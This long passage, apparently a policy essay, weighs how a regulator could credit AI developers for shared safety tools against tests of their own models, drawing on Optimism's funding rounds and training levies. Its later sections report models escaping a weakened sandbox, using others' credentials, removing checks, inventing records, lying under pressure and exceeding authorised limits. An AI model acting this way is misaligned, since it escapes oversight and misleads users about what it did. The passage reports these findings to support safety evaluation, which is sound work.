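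Five well-known companies with auditors could not use invented accounts to inflate their counts, but they could still inflate them in milder ways. If A published its suite as ten small suites, each citing the other nine, it would have 90 citations before anyone else had read them. A and B could also agree to cite each other. Counts may help a regulator find work worth examining, but they are a bad basis for deciding how many credits to award.

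### Recorded use

Wyss and colleagues could tell most fake packages from real ones by their downloads. Some spam packages had thousands of dependents but fewer than 350 downloads a week, a number that npm's maintainers think bots alone could produce. Real use is harder to fake than a citation, at least as long as nobody pays for downloads.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much an AI evaluation suite is used, since a developer might download another's suite once and run it a thousand times, or never run it. The developer's own logs would be more useful because they would show which version it ran, on which model and when. But the logs wouldn't show how much each run mattered. A developer might run one suite every night out of habit, and run another only once but stop a launch because of the result.

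Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has compared paying for work based on its recorded use with paying based on people's judgement. Since 2023, it has rewarded open-source work retroactively in its own token, OP. The idea of paying retroactively came from Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who argued that people can agree more easily on what has been useful than on what will be.

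In Round 3 of Optimism's Retro Funding, voters spent an average of 16 hours deciding how much to give each of more than 600 projects. In Round 4, in mid-2024, they instead chose and weighted measures of use, such as how many trusted users a project had, and a formula turned these into rewards. *Retro Funding 4* reports that voting took two hours on average, and that 71% of the voters surveyed thought the metrics were more accurate than reviewing projects one by one. The median reward fell from 45,000 OP to 13,000, and the top fifth of applicants received about 70% of the money.

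Round 5 went back to judging projects, and the rewards became much more equal. The pool and the number of projects also changed, so the fairest comparison is the ratio of the median reward to the average in each round. In Round 4, about 200 projects shared 10 million OP, and the median was roughly a quarter of the average. In Round 5, 79 projects shared 8 million OP, and the median of 93,000 OP was 92% of the average. The two rounds funded different kinds of work, which may explain part of the difference. But Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)* also reports that 80% of voters gave something to every project in their category, and few gave any project a very large share.

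Teams that split their work into several applications did well under those conditions. Upnode received 285,000 OP for three applications, up from 62,000 in Round 3, and Nethermind received 438,000 for two, up from 248,000. Protocol Guild, one of the largest recipients in Round 3, fell from 663,000 to 223,000. Voters also favoured visible work. In Round 6, Cervone's own organisation, Open Source Observer (OSO), received 88,000 OP for its reports. The data infrastructure behind such work had taken much more effort but received only 36,000.

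Metrics brought other problems. Ten of the sixteen measures in Round 4 depended on a model for telling real people from bots, and voters disagreed about whether the model was too strict or too lax. The round also paid a multiplier for open-source code, similar to the premium A would get for releasing its suite. More than 50 projects made their code public to apply. An audit of the 94 projects that qualified for the multiplier found problems in 20, including conflicting licences and missing code. A reward for openness therefore seems to lead developers to publish their code, but someone has to check what they publish.

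OSO's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* concludes that people are good at judging which of two projects is more valuable but bad at judging by how much, and that data can cover everything countable but miss quality. It recommends using metrics to set initial awards and having experts adjust them. Letting voters choose the award formula worked badly. According to Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8*, many voters picked the formula that favoured projects they already liked, and Optimism ended those votes.

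OSO also admits that it has no data showing that retroactive funding leads to better outcomes. It designed many of the metrics and has received rewards itself, so it had a strong incentive to find any such data.

A safety regulator could avoid some of these problems by choosing a coarse unit of use. It could count A's suite once for each rival that ran it on a model the rival was about to release, so B could not raise A's total by running the suite repeatedly. If the regulator also counted everything A released for one danger as a single output, A could not raise its total by splitting the suite.

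### Why rivals might hide their use

B to E hold the best evidence of use, but they have little reason to share it. Every credit A earns lowers A's costs, and A is their competitor. If B reports that it has just tested a model for cyberattack skills, A also learns that B has a new model nearly ready. And if B launches despite a bad result and the model later causes harm, the record of that test could hurt B in court.

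Developers might also over-report their use of each other's work. B could claim to have used A's suite in exchange for A claiming to have used B's threat model, and both would earn credits without running or reading anything.

A regulator can counter under-reporting by making B's own credits depend on reporting its use of A's suite. Running the suite on B's model counts as assurance for B at a weight of 1, so 10 units of testing earn B 10 credits. To claim them, B would have to name the suite and show that it ran the tests. B could still hide its use of the suite to hurt A, but it would then lose those 10 credits.

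Collusion calls for an outside check. Evaluators who already work inside the companies, such as the four outside organisations at OpenAI, could provide it. They could certify that B ran a particular version of A's suite on the model it was about to launch, and that B's launch review considered the result, without having to disclose the score.

The evaluators' agreements with the companies cover safety and would need a separate clause to allow access to a competitor's test records for awarding credits. Some evaluators also build their own tests. METR, for example, might have to certify how widely developers use a suite that competes with its own tasks. In that case, it should leave the job to another evaluator.

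Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, face a similar problem in tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. They propose several metrics, because each has flaws that others can make up for, and suggest giving sensitive ones only to auditors or key government officials. They also suggest that governments might publish industry-wide totals. Totals would hide little here, because with only four rivals, a count of four or zero would reveal what every one of them did. The regulator could instead wait until B had launched its model before telling A about the credits.

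### Costs that rivals avoid

Recorded use shows that rivals ran a tool, but not what they gained from it. One way to measure the gain is to estimate how much more they would have spent without it. Suppose A also releases a smaller suite that cost 20 units to build. B and C use it unchanged, so each avoids spending 20. D and E each spend 5 adapting it, so each avoids 15. The total gain is 20 + 20 + 15 + 15 = 70 units.

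The calculation assumes that each rival would otherwise have built the same suite for 20 units, but some probably wouldn't have. If the suite is worth only 8 to C, C would have gone without it, and its gain from using A's suite is 8 before adaptation costs. In general, a user's gain is the smaller of the cost of building the tool and the value of having it, minus the cost of adaptation. The table assumes that the suite is worth 25 each to B and D, and 8 each to C and E.

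| Developer | Value of the suite to it | Spent on adapting it | Avoided cost | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 25 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| D | 25 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| E | 8 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Total | | | 70 | 46 |

The four therefore gain at most 70, provided each could have built the suite for about what A spent. They would gain less if they could have built one suite together or used a free one that was nearly as good. This limit does not apply to the public, which might gain far more than E does if the suite leads E to fix a dangerous model.

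The regulator should not simply give A 70 credits for the 20 units it spent on the suite. That would be a weight of 3.5, almost twice the earlier 1.8, and would let those 20 units replace 70 units of other safety work.

An avoided-cost measure also gives developers new reasons to misstate their costs. If A claims that the suite cost 25 units instead of 20, the avoided cost rises from 70 to 90, because the extra 5 units count once for each of the four rivals. D has a reason to overstate what it spent on adaptation. If it claims 8 units instead of 5, it earns three more credits as assurance for its own model, and A loses three.

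An independent estimate of the cost of rebuilding the suite would correct for A's exaggeration. The estimate would need a date, since AI is making software cheaper to write. Chan and colleagues note that AI already generates half of Google's new code. If, a year later, an AI agent could rebuild A's suite for 2 units, a rival that started using the suite then would save at most 2 units. Deciding what to test may have been the hard part, but anyone can copy those decisions from the published suite, so the cost of rebuilding will understate their value.

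### Reductions in risk

To value A's suite by the harm it prevents, a regulator would need to know how likely a serious accident would be at each rival with and without the suite, and how much damage it would do. Suppose an accident would do 100,000 units of damage and the suite lowers B's annual risk from 1% to 0.9%. The suite is then worth 100 units a year at B alone, but only 10 if it lowers the risk to 0.99%.

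No one could tell from accident records which of these is right. Researchers would need about 150,000 years of one developer's operations with the suite, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting even the larger reduction at the usual level of statistical significance. Any estimate has to rely on expert judgement or on a model with assumed risks, and A could raise its credits by choosing favourable assumptions.

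Changes in B's decisions are a more practical sign of lower risk. An evaluator inside B could record whether a result from A's suite led B to delay a launch, add a safeguard or retrain a model. This evidence is in B's internal review files. The measure would miss problems that B fixed early because it knew the test was coming. It might also reward A for a suite that raises many false alarms, so the evaluator should check whether each problem was real.

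Experts could also compare tools without quantifying the risk. OSO found that people are better at making comparisons than at judging amounts. A panel that can't say whether a suite prevents 10 or 100 units of harm may still agree that it prevents more than another suite, and the regulator could use the ranking to adjust awards based on use.

### Dividing credit for joint products

A useful tool often has several makers. Suppose A writes a testing framework like Inspect, and B writes a set of test questions for it. The framework alone is worth 10, because developers can use it with their own questions. The questions are worth nothing without the framework, but the two together are worth 40.

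A record of use could easily give all the credit for a shared output to one of its contributors. Optimism had this problem in Round 4 with digital artworks that artists created through platforms such as Zora. Its rules counted the artworks as the platforms' work, so the artists got a share only because the platforms passed on some of their own rewards.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, splits the total by giving each part the average of what it adds across every order in which the parts could be combined. If the framework comes first, it adds 10 and the questions add 30. If the questions come first, they add nothing and the framework adds 40. The framework's share is therefore 25, the average of 10 and 40, and the questions' share is 15, the average of 30 and 0. The shares add up to 40, and the questions receive a share even though they add nothing on their own.

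The rule needs a value for every combination of parts. Two parts have three combinations, five have 31 and ten have 1,023, so the rule suits products with a few large contributions. Someone also has to estimate those values, which involves all the difficulties of the measures above.

Contributors can inflate their shares by splitting their work. Suppose A releases the framework as two packages, neither of which works without the other. The questions now add 30 only if they arrive after both packages, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so their share falls to 10. A's packages get 15 each, or 30 in all, up from 25 for the same software. As in Optimism's fifth round, the remedy is to treat everything one developer contributes to a product as a single part.

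The Shapley value is less suitable when the framework already exists and the regulator wants someone to write questions for it. The questions would then add 30, and a reward of 15 could be too little to persuade anyone to write them. If A has already earned credit for the framework, the regulator could give B credit for everything the questions add. That would be hard on A if it had built the framework expecting a share of what others made with it, so the regulator should announce the rule before either starts work.

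### Credit on release or after a review

Most of this evidence arrives only after a tool has been in use for a while. The regulator could award credits on release, when it knows little more than the cost, or wait two or three years and see who used the tool.

Waiting protects the regulator from crediting tools that nobody wants, but it makes shared work much less attractive to A. If A's 40-unit suite earns nothing in its first year, A still needs 100 credits from other work, so it has to spend 140 units that year or pay for the missing credits. At a discount rate of 10% a year, 72 credits in three years are also worth only about 54 today. If A also thinks the suite has only an even chance of proving useful, the regulator has to offer 192 credits for a success to match 72 on release. That award would let A skip nearly two years of other safety work.

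A would also have to trust the regulator to keep its promise. Optimism found that software builders strongly preferred regular, predictable rewards to large, infrequent ones, and in 2025 it moved from yearly to monthly payments. It said these would continue the next season, but its *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) shows that it started no new rounds and forecasts no payments before May 2027. Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) attributes the pause to a new focus on its core product and business customers, so the pause doesn't show that retroactive rewards fail. But anyone who built a tool in late 2025 hoping for a later reward had nowhere to apply. A legal obligation would be harder to suspend, although a later government could still change the weights.

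Suites become outdated faster than threat models, so credits awarded after three years would often come too late to support the work of keeping a suite useful. A later review suits threat models better, because their influence on other developers' plans may take years to show.

For suites, the regulator could tie the later instalments to evidence of use. Under the schedule described earlier, A receives 48 credits on release and 12 in each of the next two years if it maintains the suite. The regulator could award each year's 12 credits in parts, giving A 3 for each of its four rivals that used the suite on a model it was about to release. A would still get the full 72 credits if all four rivals used the suite in both years, and would lose only 3 if one rival hid its use in one year.

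If two rivals used the suite in both years, A would earn 60 credits. Ignoring the discount for waiting, that amount would leave A indifferent between building the suite and running deeper tests of its own model. A would therefore build the suite if it expected three or four rivals to use it, and test its own model if it expected one or none.

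## Separating new work from work that would have been done anyway

Some of the tools that earn credits would have been released without a credit scheme. Anthropic, for example, released Petri in 2025, when no law required it to do safety research. Work is additional if the developer would not have done it, or would not have released it, without the credit. A premium for work that isn't additional leads to no new work or releases, and under an obligation the developer can use the extra credits to skip other safety work.

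Suppose developer A would have built and released its 40-unit suite anyway. The industry gets the same suite whether the weight is 1 or 1.8, but at 1.8 A does 32 units less of other safety work.

An obligation of 100 credits sets a total, so work can count towards it at cost even if A would have done it anyway. The problem is the extra 0.8, a premium that is meant to change what A does and is wasted on any work A would have done at a weight of 1.

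In the earlier invented example, a developer spends 22 units on shared work under a flat rule and 40 at a weight of 1.8. More than half the premium therefore goes to work that isn't additional. If the regulator applied the premium only to shared work above 22 units, the developer would spend about 49 units on shared work and 29 on its own model, for a total of 78, up from 68. But the regulator can't observe the 22 units, because they are what the developer would have spent if the flat rule were in force.

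### Choosing a baseline

The regulator has to estimate how much work would have been done anyway. This estimate is called a baseline. Suppose A released work costing 30 units last year and 35 this year. Credit at cost counts all 35, while a rule that credits only the increase over last year counts 5. The table compares these with other possible baselines, using invented numbers.

| Baseline | Units counted | Behaviour it invites |
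|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | Claiming for tools A would have released anyway |
| Last year's spending (30) | 5 | Holding tools back and releasing them in bursts |
| A fixed past year (20) | 15 | Claiming ordinary growth as new effort |
| Average of the other four developers (25) | 10 | Claiming for long-standing habits |
| Project by project (one tool costing 12 judged to be new) | 12 | Pretending that planned releases were in doubt |

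If the year-on-year rule applied to every credit, it would penalize A for its good record. A's 35 units would earn 5 credits, so A would need 95 more from other work and spend 130 units in all. Developer B, which released nothing last year and 35 units this year, would earn 35 credits for them and spend 100 units in all. Applying the rule only to the premium would reduce the difference in credits but not remove it. At a weight of 1.8, A would earn 39 credits for its 35 units and B would earn 63.

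A rolling baseline also removes most of the incentive to release more. An extra unit that A releases this year earns 0.8 of a credit in premium, but it also raises next year's baseline, which loses A 0.8 of a credit then. At a discount rate of 10%, the net gain is about 0.07 of a credit, so the effective weight is 1.07. A would earn more by saving up its tools and releasing them in batches. Releasing 35 units every year earns no premium, whereas releasing 70 units every second year earns a premium of 56 credits each time. This pattern is bad for evaluation suites because they need regular upkeep.

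A baseline from a fixed past year avoids this, because nothing A does now can change it. In 1989 the US Congress moved its research tax credit from a rolling three-year base to one built on the years 1984–88. The base year has to be over before anyone announces the rule, or developers will hold tools back to keep the baseline low. Fixed baselines also become less accurate over time. A developer whose research budget has tripled will probably release more than it used to without any encouragement. Expressing the baseline as a share of research spending would account for that growth, but it wouldn't help with new developers, which have no past releases to measure.

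An average of the other developers' releases works as a baseline for newcomers, and A can't lower it by holding tools back. But it is weak evidence of what A would have done anyway. If A has always released more than its rivals, it earns credit every year for carrying on as before. A developer that goes from 2 units to 15 may have changed more than any other, but it gets no credit if the average is 25.

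Judging each project separately is the most direct way to assess whether the work would have been done anyway, but A knows the answer and the regulator doesn't. The regulator could ask for internal plans and launch schedules, but A would soon learn to write plans that made every release look uncertain. A might also hold back a finished tool until the regulator had approved the premium. Judging kinds of work would be safer. Upkeep brings developers much less publicity than launches do, so a premium for upkeep is more likely to lead to work they wouldn't otherwise have done.

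Another remedy needs no separate baseline for each developer. In the invented example, a developer loses about 18 credits when the premium is withheld from its first 22 units. The regulator could instead apply the premium to all shared work and raise the obligation from 100 credits to 118. The developer would still do 49 units of shared work and 29 of its own. Developers that would have released more than 22 units anyway would gain a little and the others would lose a little, but none could change the obligation by holding tools back. The regulator would need only a rough average baseline for the industry.

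### The year-on-year test in a tax proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25% tax credit with a year-on-year test, which the group calls a "maintenance of effort" provision. The test could determine only whether a company is eligible, in which case a company that passes would get the credit on everything it spent, or it could limit the credit to the increase in its spending.

The group's memo lists the provision among the requirements for qualifying, next to the duty to publish, which suggests that it is a threshold. Haykel's worked example also suggests this, because it applies the 25% to all $40 million of a company's spending. The example gives no figure for the year before, so it would also be consistent with a limit if the company had previously spent nothing, but that would be an odd case to choose.

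Suppose the company's spending rose from $39 million to $40 million, and that the 25% is an ordinary credit. The test would allow a credit of $250,000 if read as a limit and $10 million if read as a threshold. Haykel writes that the provision ensures the credit encourages new investment rather than subsidising existing investment, but a threshold does not ensure this, because the company would also receive credit for the $39 million it was already spending. Under a threshold, the company could raise its spending by one dollar a year and collect about $100 million before the credit expired after ten years. A company that spent $60 million in one year on an unusually large project would lose the whole credit the next year unless it spent even more.

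### Relabelled research in China

A threshold also makes relabelling attractive, because renaming a small amount of spending can bring in a large sum. China's InnoCom programme gives companies a lower rate of corporate income tax if their research spending exceeds a share of sales that varies with the size of those sales. A company's after-tax value therefore jumps when it crosses the threshold, which economists call a notch.

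Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied how companies responded to tax cuts tied to research spending in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. They used tax records and the variation created by a 2008 tax reform. Reported research rose significantly, partly because companies relabelled other expenses, including some administrative costs, as research. Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling made up 24.2% of reported research.

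If the same share applied to A's suite, about 10 of its 40 units would be relabelled work. The Chinese figure comes from ordinary commercial research, so it shouldn't be used as a forecast for five AI developers under close audit. But it shows that relabelling can be large even when much of the response is real.

In simulations, Chen and colleagues also found that notches work better than tax credits where relabelling is common. A likely reason is that an ordinary credit pays for every relabelled yuan, while a notch pays nothing to a company that relabels a little and stays below the line. This favours thresholds, but only demanding ones. Under the American proposal, the line is the company's own spending last year, so a company whose spending hasn't changed can cross it by relabelling a trivial sum. A pay-or-play obligation has no jump, since every missing credit costs the same, so A gains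 equally from each false credit up to the hundredth and nothing from any after that.

### Who pays for training that other firms can use

No research obligation has a track record, but several governments have required firms to spend a minimum on training workers, and that training can also benefit rivals. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic theory in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), which distinguished general training from specific training. General skills are also useful with other employers, as Acemoglu and Pischke (1999) put it in *Beyond Becker*. Welding is an example. Specific skills, such as knowing how to use one firm's own ordering system, raise a worker's output only at that firm.

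If a firm in a competitive labour market pays for general training, it then has to match the wage rivals would offer the worker, so it recovers nothing. Becker predicted that workers would pay for general training, for instance by accepting lower wages while they learned, and that firms would invest in specific training.

A shared evaluation suite resembles general training, and tests of A's own model resemble specific training. But workers have a reason to pay for general training because they take its benefits to their next job. The benefits of an open suite are spread over B, C, D and E, so nobody has the same reason to pay for it. On this reasoning, the market should undersupply shared tools more than it undersupplies general training.

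Firms pay for more general training than Becker's theory predicts. The economists Loewenstein and Spletzer found that American employers often paid for outside seminars and courses that appeared to teach general skills. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) suggests that this happens because the chance to provide specific training gives an employer a reason to invest in general skills too. Something similar could explain why developers release testing frameworks. Developer A needs a framework to test its own model, and releasing it afterward takes little extra work. A premium on the framework would then reward A for something it was going to build anyway.

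### What train-or-pay levies did

In 1971, France adopted a train-or-pay levy, which requires an employer to spend a minimum share of its payroll on training or pay the difference to the state. *The French Mandate to Spend on Training* (Bishop, 1993) reports that the minimum rose from 0.8% of payroll to 1.2% by 1987, while spending on formal training rose from 1.35% in 1972 to 3.14% in 1990.

The minimum can explain only part of this rise. Two-thirds of the workers at firms subject to the levy worked for firms that regularly exceeded the minimum and so had nothing to gain from further training credits. Since 1984, a separate tax credit had given these firms 25% of any increase in their training budget over the previous year. Bishop thinks this was probably their main reason to expand training.

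Another 27% of workers were at firms that reported spending exactly the minimum. According to the levy's administrators, many smaller firms stopped counting their spending once they reached it. Bishop could not tell how much of the response was real change rather than creative accounting.

For firms below the minimum, each franc of training saved a franc of tax, so training cost them nothing. Some administrators feared that this had made firms careless about its price. In terms of the earlier formula, the shadow cost was close to 1. Bishop suggested that an American levy credit only 20 or 25 cents per dollar of training, so that firms would still bear most of the cost. With a 1% levy and a credit of 20 cents, the largest firms would have a reason to expand training until they spent more than 5% of payroll on it. Similarly, under a pay-or-play rule that charges 0.5 per missing credit, A bears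 half the cost of its last unit of work.

Bishop would also have credited 40 cents per dollar for good apprenticeships, because they bring particularly large benefits to others. This amounts to a credit weight of 2 for work with large spillovers.

Quebec copied the French levy in 1995, with a minimum of 1% of payroll. It later exempted smaller employers in two steps, so researchers could see what happened when the obligation ended. In 2015 the province exempted employers with payrolls between $1 million and $2 million. *Rapport d'évaluation* (Savard and Blais, 2020), a study for Quebec's employment ministry, found that 85.4% of employers in this group offered structured training in 2014 and 70.7% in 2018. The share moved by less than three percentage points in every other size group. After allowing for differences between employers, Savard and Blais estimated that the exemption lowered the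 share by 14 to 17 percentage points.

The obligation made a difference, but about five in six employers that trained under it would apparently have offered some training anyway. The figures don't measure how much training each employer provided. The drop was 17 points among employers that had not recently innovated and 8 points among those that had, which suggests that firms with their own reasons to train mostly kept training. AI developers launching a well-publicised test suite are probably more like the innovators.

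The earlier exemption, in 2004, seems to have changed the kind of training more than the amount. *Do Train-or-Pay Schemes Really Increase Training Levels?* (Dostie, 2012) compared medium-sized workplaces, most of which the law no longer covered, with smaller and larger ones, and used Ontario, which had no such change, as a further control. The share of employees receiving classroom training fell by 7.1 percentage points, while the share receiving informal on-the-job training rose by 10.9 points. Dostie concluded that the levy had changed the mix of training without raising the total.

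That conclusion depends heavily on the comparison with Ontario. Within Quebec alone, classroom training fell by 9.9 points, and the 3.7-point rise in on-the-job training could easily have been due to chance. Savard and Blais did not measure informal training, which may also have replaced some of the structured training that disappeared after 2015. *Employee Training in Canada*, which compared surveys from 1994 and 2003, found that the law had no effect on how many men their employers trained.

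Employers also seem to have favoured training that was easy to prove. *The Effects of a Training Levy on Training Characteristics and Outcomes* (Gagnon and Smith, 2013) reports that 18% of Quebec employees received on-the-job training, compared with 35% in Ontario, while rates of formal training were similar. In service industries, outside trainers provided 64% of Quebec's formal training and 48% of Ontario's. These differences fit what a firm worried about an audit would do, since outside trainers send invoices, unlike colleagues who teach on the job. But Gagnon and Smith had no data from before the law, so the differences could be older than the levy.

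An AI developer under a research obligation would be tempted to favor work that is easy to document. Fees for outside testers and hours on a computing cluster are much easier to document than the time an engineer spends helping a rival's staff understand a threat model. A regulator that demanded proof of every hour would get less of this informal help, even if total reported spending went up.

Since a 2016 amendment, the body that oversees Quebec's law has been able to count some kinds of training, such as work placements, at more or less than their cost. This is a real credit weight, but the evaluation by Savard and Blais covers the exemption and does not test the effect of the weights. Dostie, Dufour and Merrigan (2026) conclude in *Étude rétrospective et prospective de la loi favorisant le développement* that the law has clearly raised formal training. They still find its effectiveness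 hard to judge because nobody has properly studied the quality of the extra training, its effect on productivity, or how the mix of training changed.

Australia's levy, the Training Guarantee, lasted only a few years. According to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, training qualified only if it had defined aims and a suitably qualified person had approved it, so this levy also favoured formal courses. The government suspended it in July 1994 and abolished it two years later. Australian Bureau of Statistics figures show that training spending fell from 2.86% of wages in 1993 to 2.54% in 1996, and that the share of employers providing structured training fell from 22.6% to 17.8%. There is no comparison group, so these declines may have had other causes. As in Quebec, most of the training continued after the obligation ended.

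### When a free tool replaces a rival's own work

A tool can be new for A and still add little to the industry if it replaces work that B, C, D and E would have done. The same objection applies to safety work by charities and governments. A company has commercial reasons to spend on safety until its models are reliable enough for customers and unlikely to cause a scandal. If outsiders do part of that work, the company can stop sooner, and total effort hardly changes. Outside work might even reduce later effort by preventing small accidents that would have alarmed the public and led governments to demand more safety work.

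The objection that companies would have done the work anyway is strongest for work they have good commercial reasons to do, such as stopping agents from deleting customers' files. It is much weaker for work on dangers that mainly affect outsiders, because companies might never have paid for it.

A binding minimum changes the outcome even for commercial work. Suppose B planned to spend 100 units on safety, including 20 on building a suite, and A then releases one that serves just as well. Without an obligation, B could keep the 20 units. If B owes 100 credits, it has to spend those 20 units on other safety work, so A's suite adds to the industry's total effort even though B would have built the same thing.

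This protection weakens if B was already doing more than the minimum. If B had planned to spend 115 units, it could drop 15 of the 20 and stop at 100. If it had planned to spend 120 or more, it could drop all 20. A minimum set below what developers already spend therefore doesn't resolve the objection.

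## Keeping credit for shared work from displacing tests of each developer's own models

Building a shared suite can also displace safety work inside the company that makes it. Developer A began the year with one good team, which could either build the suite or test A's new model more deeply. Anyone can inspect the suite, and A gets the praise for it. The deeper tests produce a confidential file on the faults of A's own product, and an official who reads it can't easily tell whether the team searched hard or made little effort. A has little to announce if the tests go well and may have to postpone a launch if they go badly. Once a premium has made the two jobs equally attractive in credits, these differences give A reason to choose the suite.

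The regulator has a similar bias toward shared work, because it can tell a legislature that developers released fourteen tools this year but would struggle to show that five confidential files were better than last year's.

Even experienced readers find assurance hard to score. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reviews the system card (a long safety document) that Anthropic published with its newest models. In one exercise, expert teams used the model to plan work in biology, and no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model is still below the company's next danger threshold, but asks what score would have reached it. An official deciding whether that exercise deserved 10 credits or 30 would have the same difficulty.

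### What happens when one job is easier to measure

Economists have studied this problem in ordinary employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who has several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. For example, if a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on curiosity or clear argument, which the tests miss. The school may do better to pay a flat salary. The model can therefore explain why, as Holmstrom and Milgrom put it, employers pay fixed wages "even when good, objective output measures are available".

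Suppose a regulator can measure tool work but not careful assurance, and so can reward only the tool work. Let B₁ be the value to society of one more unit of tool work, B₂ the value of one more unit of careful assurance, and d the amount of assurance that each extra unit of tool work displaces. If the regulator measures tool work accurately, the best reward per unit of it is:

α = B₁ − d·B₂

The displacement d equals C₁₂/C₂₂, where C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of tool work raises the developer's cost of the next unit of assurance, and C₂₂ is how much an extra unit of assurance raises that cost. If the same few engineers do both jobs, C₁₂ is positive and tool work displaces assurance. The full formula also lowers the reward when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, but this adjustment matters less for a large company with audited accounts.

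For example, suppose a unit of tool work is worth 3 and a unit of careful assurance is worth 4. If each unit of tool work displaces half a unit of assurance, the best reward for tool work is 1. If it displaces three quarters of a unit, the best reward is zero, even though the tools are valuable and easy to measure. If tool work instead makes assurance easier, and each unit adds a quarter of a unit of assurance, the best reward rises to 4.

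The result applies only when the two jobs compete for something scarce. If money were the only constraint, there would be little displacement, because A could hire a second team. But people who can find a subtle fault in a new model are hard to hire, and they are often the same people who would write a good suite. A flat reward also works only if the worker does some of the unmeasured job without extra pay. Developers do test their own models voluntarily, because they lose customers when their models fail, but they probably test less than the public would want.

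Under a research obligation, unlike in the simple model, an auditor can measure the hours and compute that A spends on its own model, but not the care A takes. The scheme credits those hours and compute at a weight of 1. A could therefore move effort from its own model to shared tools. It could also move effort within its own-model work, from difficult searches for unknown faults to easy reruns of last year's tests on more chips. A lower premium or a minimum for own-model spending would limit the move to shared tools but not the move to reruns.

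### When shared tools make assurance cheaper

The sign of d therefore matters most, and there is a good argument that it is often negative. Suppose developer B needs 10 units for a thorough test, 8 to design and build it and 2 to run it and study the results. With A's suite, B spends 3 on adaptation instead of 8 on design and building, so each test takes 5. If B spends 60 units on its own model, it now gets twelve thorough tests instead of six.

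But B might want only six tests. It would then have 30 units to spare, and its model would be no better tested than before. The obligation would require B to earn those 30 credits another way, which it could do at a weight of 1.8 by spending 16.7 units on a tool of its own. Cheaper tests lead to more testing only if B wants more tests or the rules require it to keep spending the same amount on them.

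While a developer is building a shared test suite, the engineers working on it are not testing the developer's own model. Once the suite exists, the developer can run it as easily as anyone else, so the shared work then helps with its own testing. The most dangerous time for a developer to build shared tools is the few months before it launches a model of its own.

Shared work also depends on ideas that come from developers testing their own models. OpenAI uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour in its models, and the agents change the tasks and surroundings as they go. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in OpenAI's standard tests, the company confirms the finding and builds a fixed test that it can run on later models. If developers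 stopped examining their own models closely, the next shared test suites would cover old faults and miss new ones.

Shared work and tests of a developer's own models are most clearly complements when a safety argument fails without either one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its view of the danger from misaligned models with eight main claims. One is that its threat modelling is sufficient, and another company could reuse much of the work behind that claim. Others concern particular models, such as the claims that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that their specific training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden faults. Even a perfect threat model would leave those claims unsupported, and perfect tests would be little use if the threat model had missed the main route to disaster. In an argument of this kind, further effort helps most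 on whichever part is weaker, and a fixed premium of 0.8 for one part does not adjust for this.

### Results that no rival could have supplied

Models differ too much, even within one company, for a developer to cut back on testing its own. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Anthropic recorded how often each model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox.

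| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

All five models took the same test, and the highest rate was more than twelve times the lowest. With 1,800 scenarios, the standard error on a rate near 3% is about 0.4 percentage points, so the order of the last two models isn't meaningful, but the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 is far too large to be chance. The result for Mythos 5 would have been a very poor predictor of the result for Mythos 5.2, even though the two share a name and were released a few months apart. Mythos 5.2 did better than its predecessor, but a future model could do worse.

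A low rate might also reflect a model's suspicion that it is being tested, which is common in Mythos 5.2. But this is unlikely to explain the whole table. Anthropic's audits found test awareness in similar shares of transcripts for Opus 5.5 (36%) and Mythos 5.1 (35%), according to figures that cheema collected, yet their sandbox rates were 3.3% and 21%.

A new model can also improve in one way and get worse in another. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models, more often following instructions to assert things it knew to be false. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks people use to get forbidden answers. But AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1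 Astra release over safety concerns*.

OpenAI did not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in its planned form. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model fell short at staying within what the user had authorised and at telling the user accurately what it had done. Jain adds that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at persisting when a task got difficult, but that persistence can lead a model past the limits it was given.

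OpenAI could have discovered all this by running a rival's test suite on its own model, but not by relying on the rival's results, because the fault came from how one version of one model balanced persisting with a task against staying within its permissions.

Two products can need separate tests even when they share a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The sandbox result is relevant to both, but a Mythos customer can learn very little from a test of Fable's safeguards.

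### No limit, a cap, two quotas or a gate

Suppose each developer owes 100 credits, shared work has a weight of 1.8 (derived earlier), and a developer wants to meet its obligation as cheaply as possible. Its spending on tests of its own models then depends on which limits the regulator puts on shared credits.

| Rule | Shared work | Own-model work | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on shared credits | 55.6 | 0 | 55.6 |
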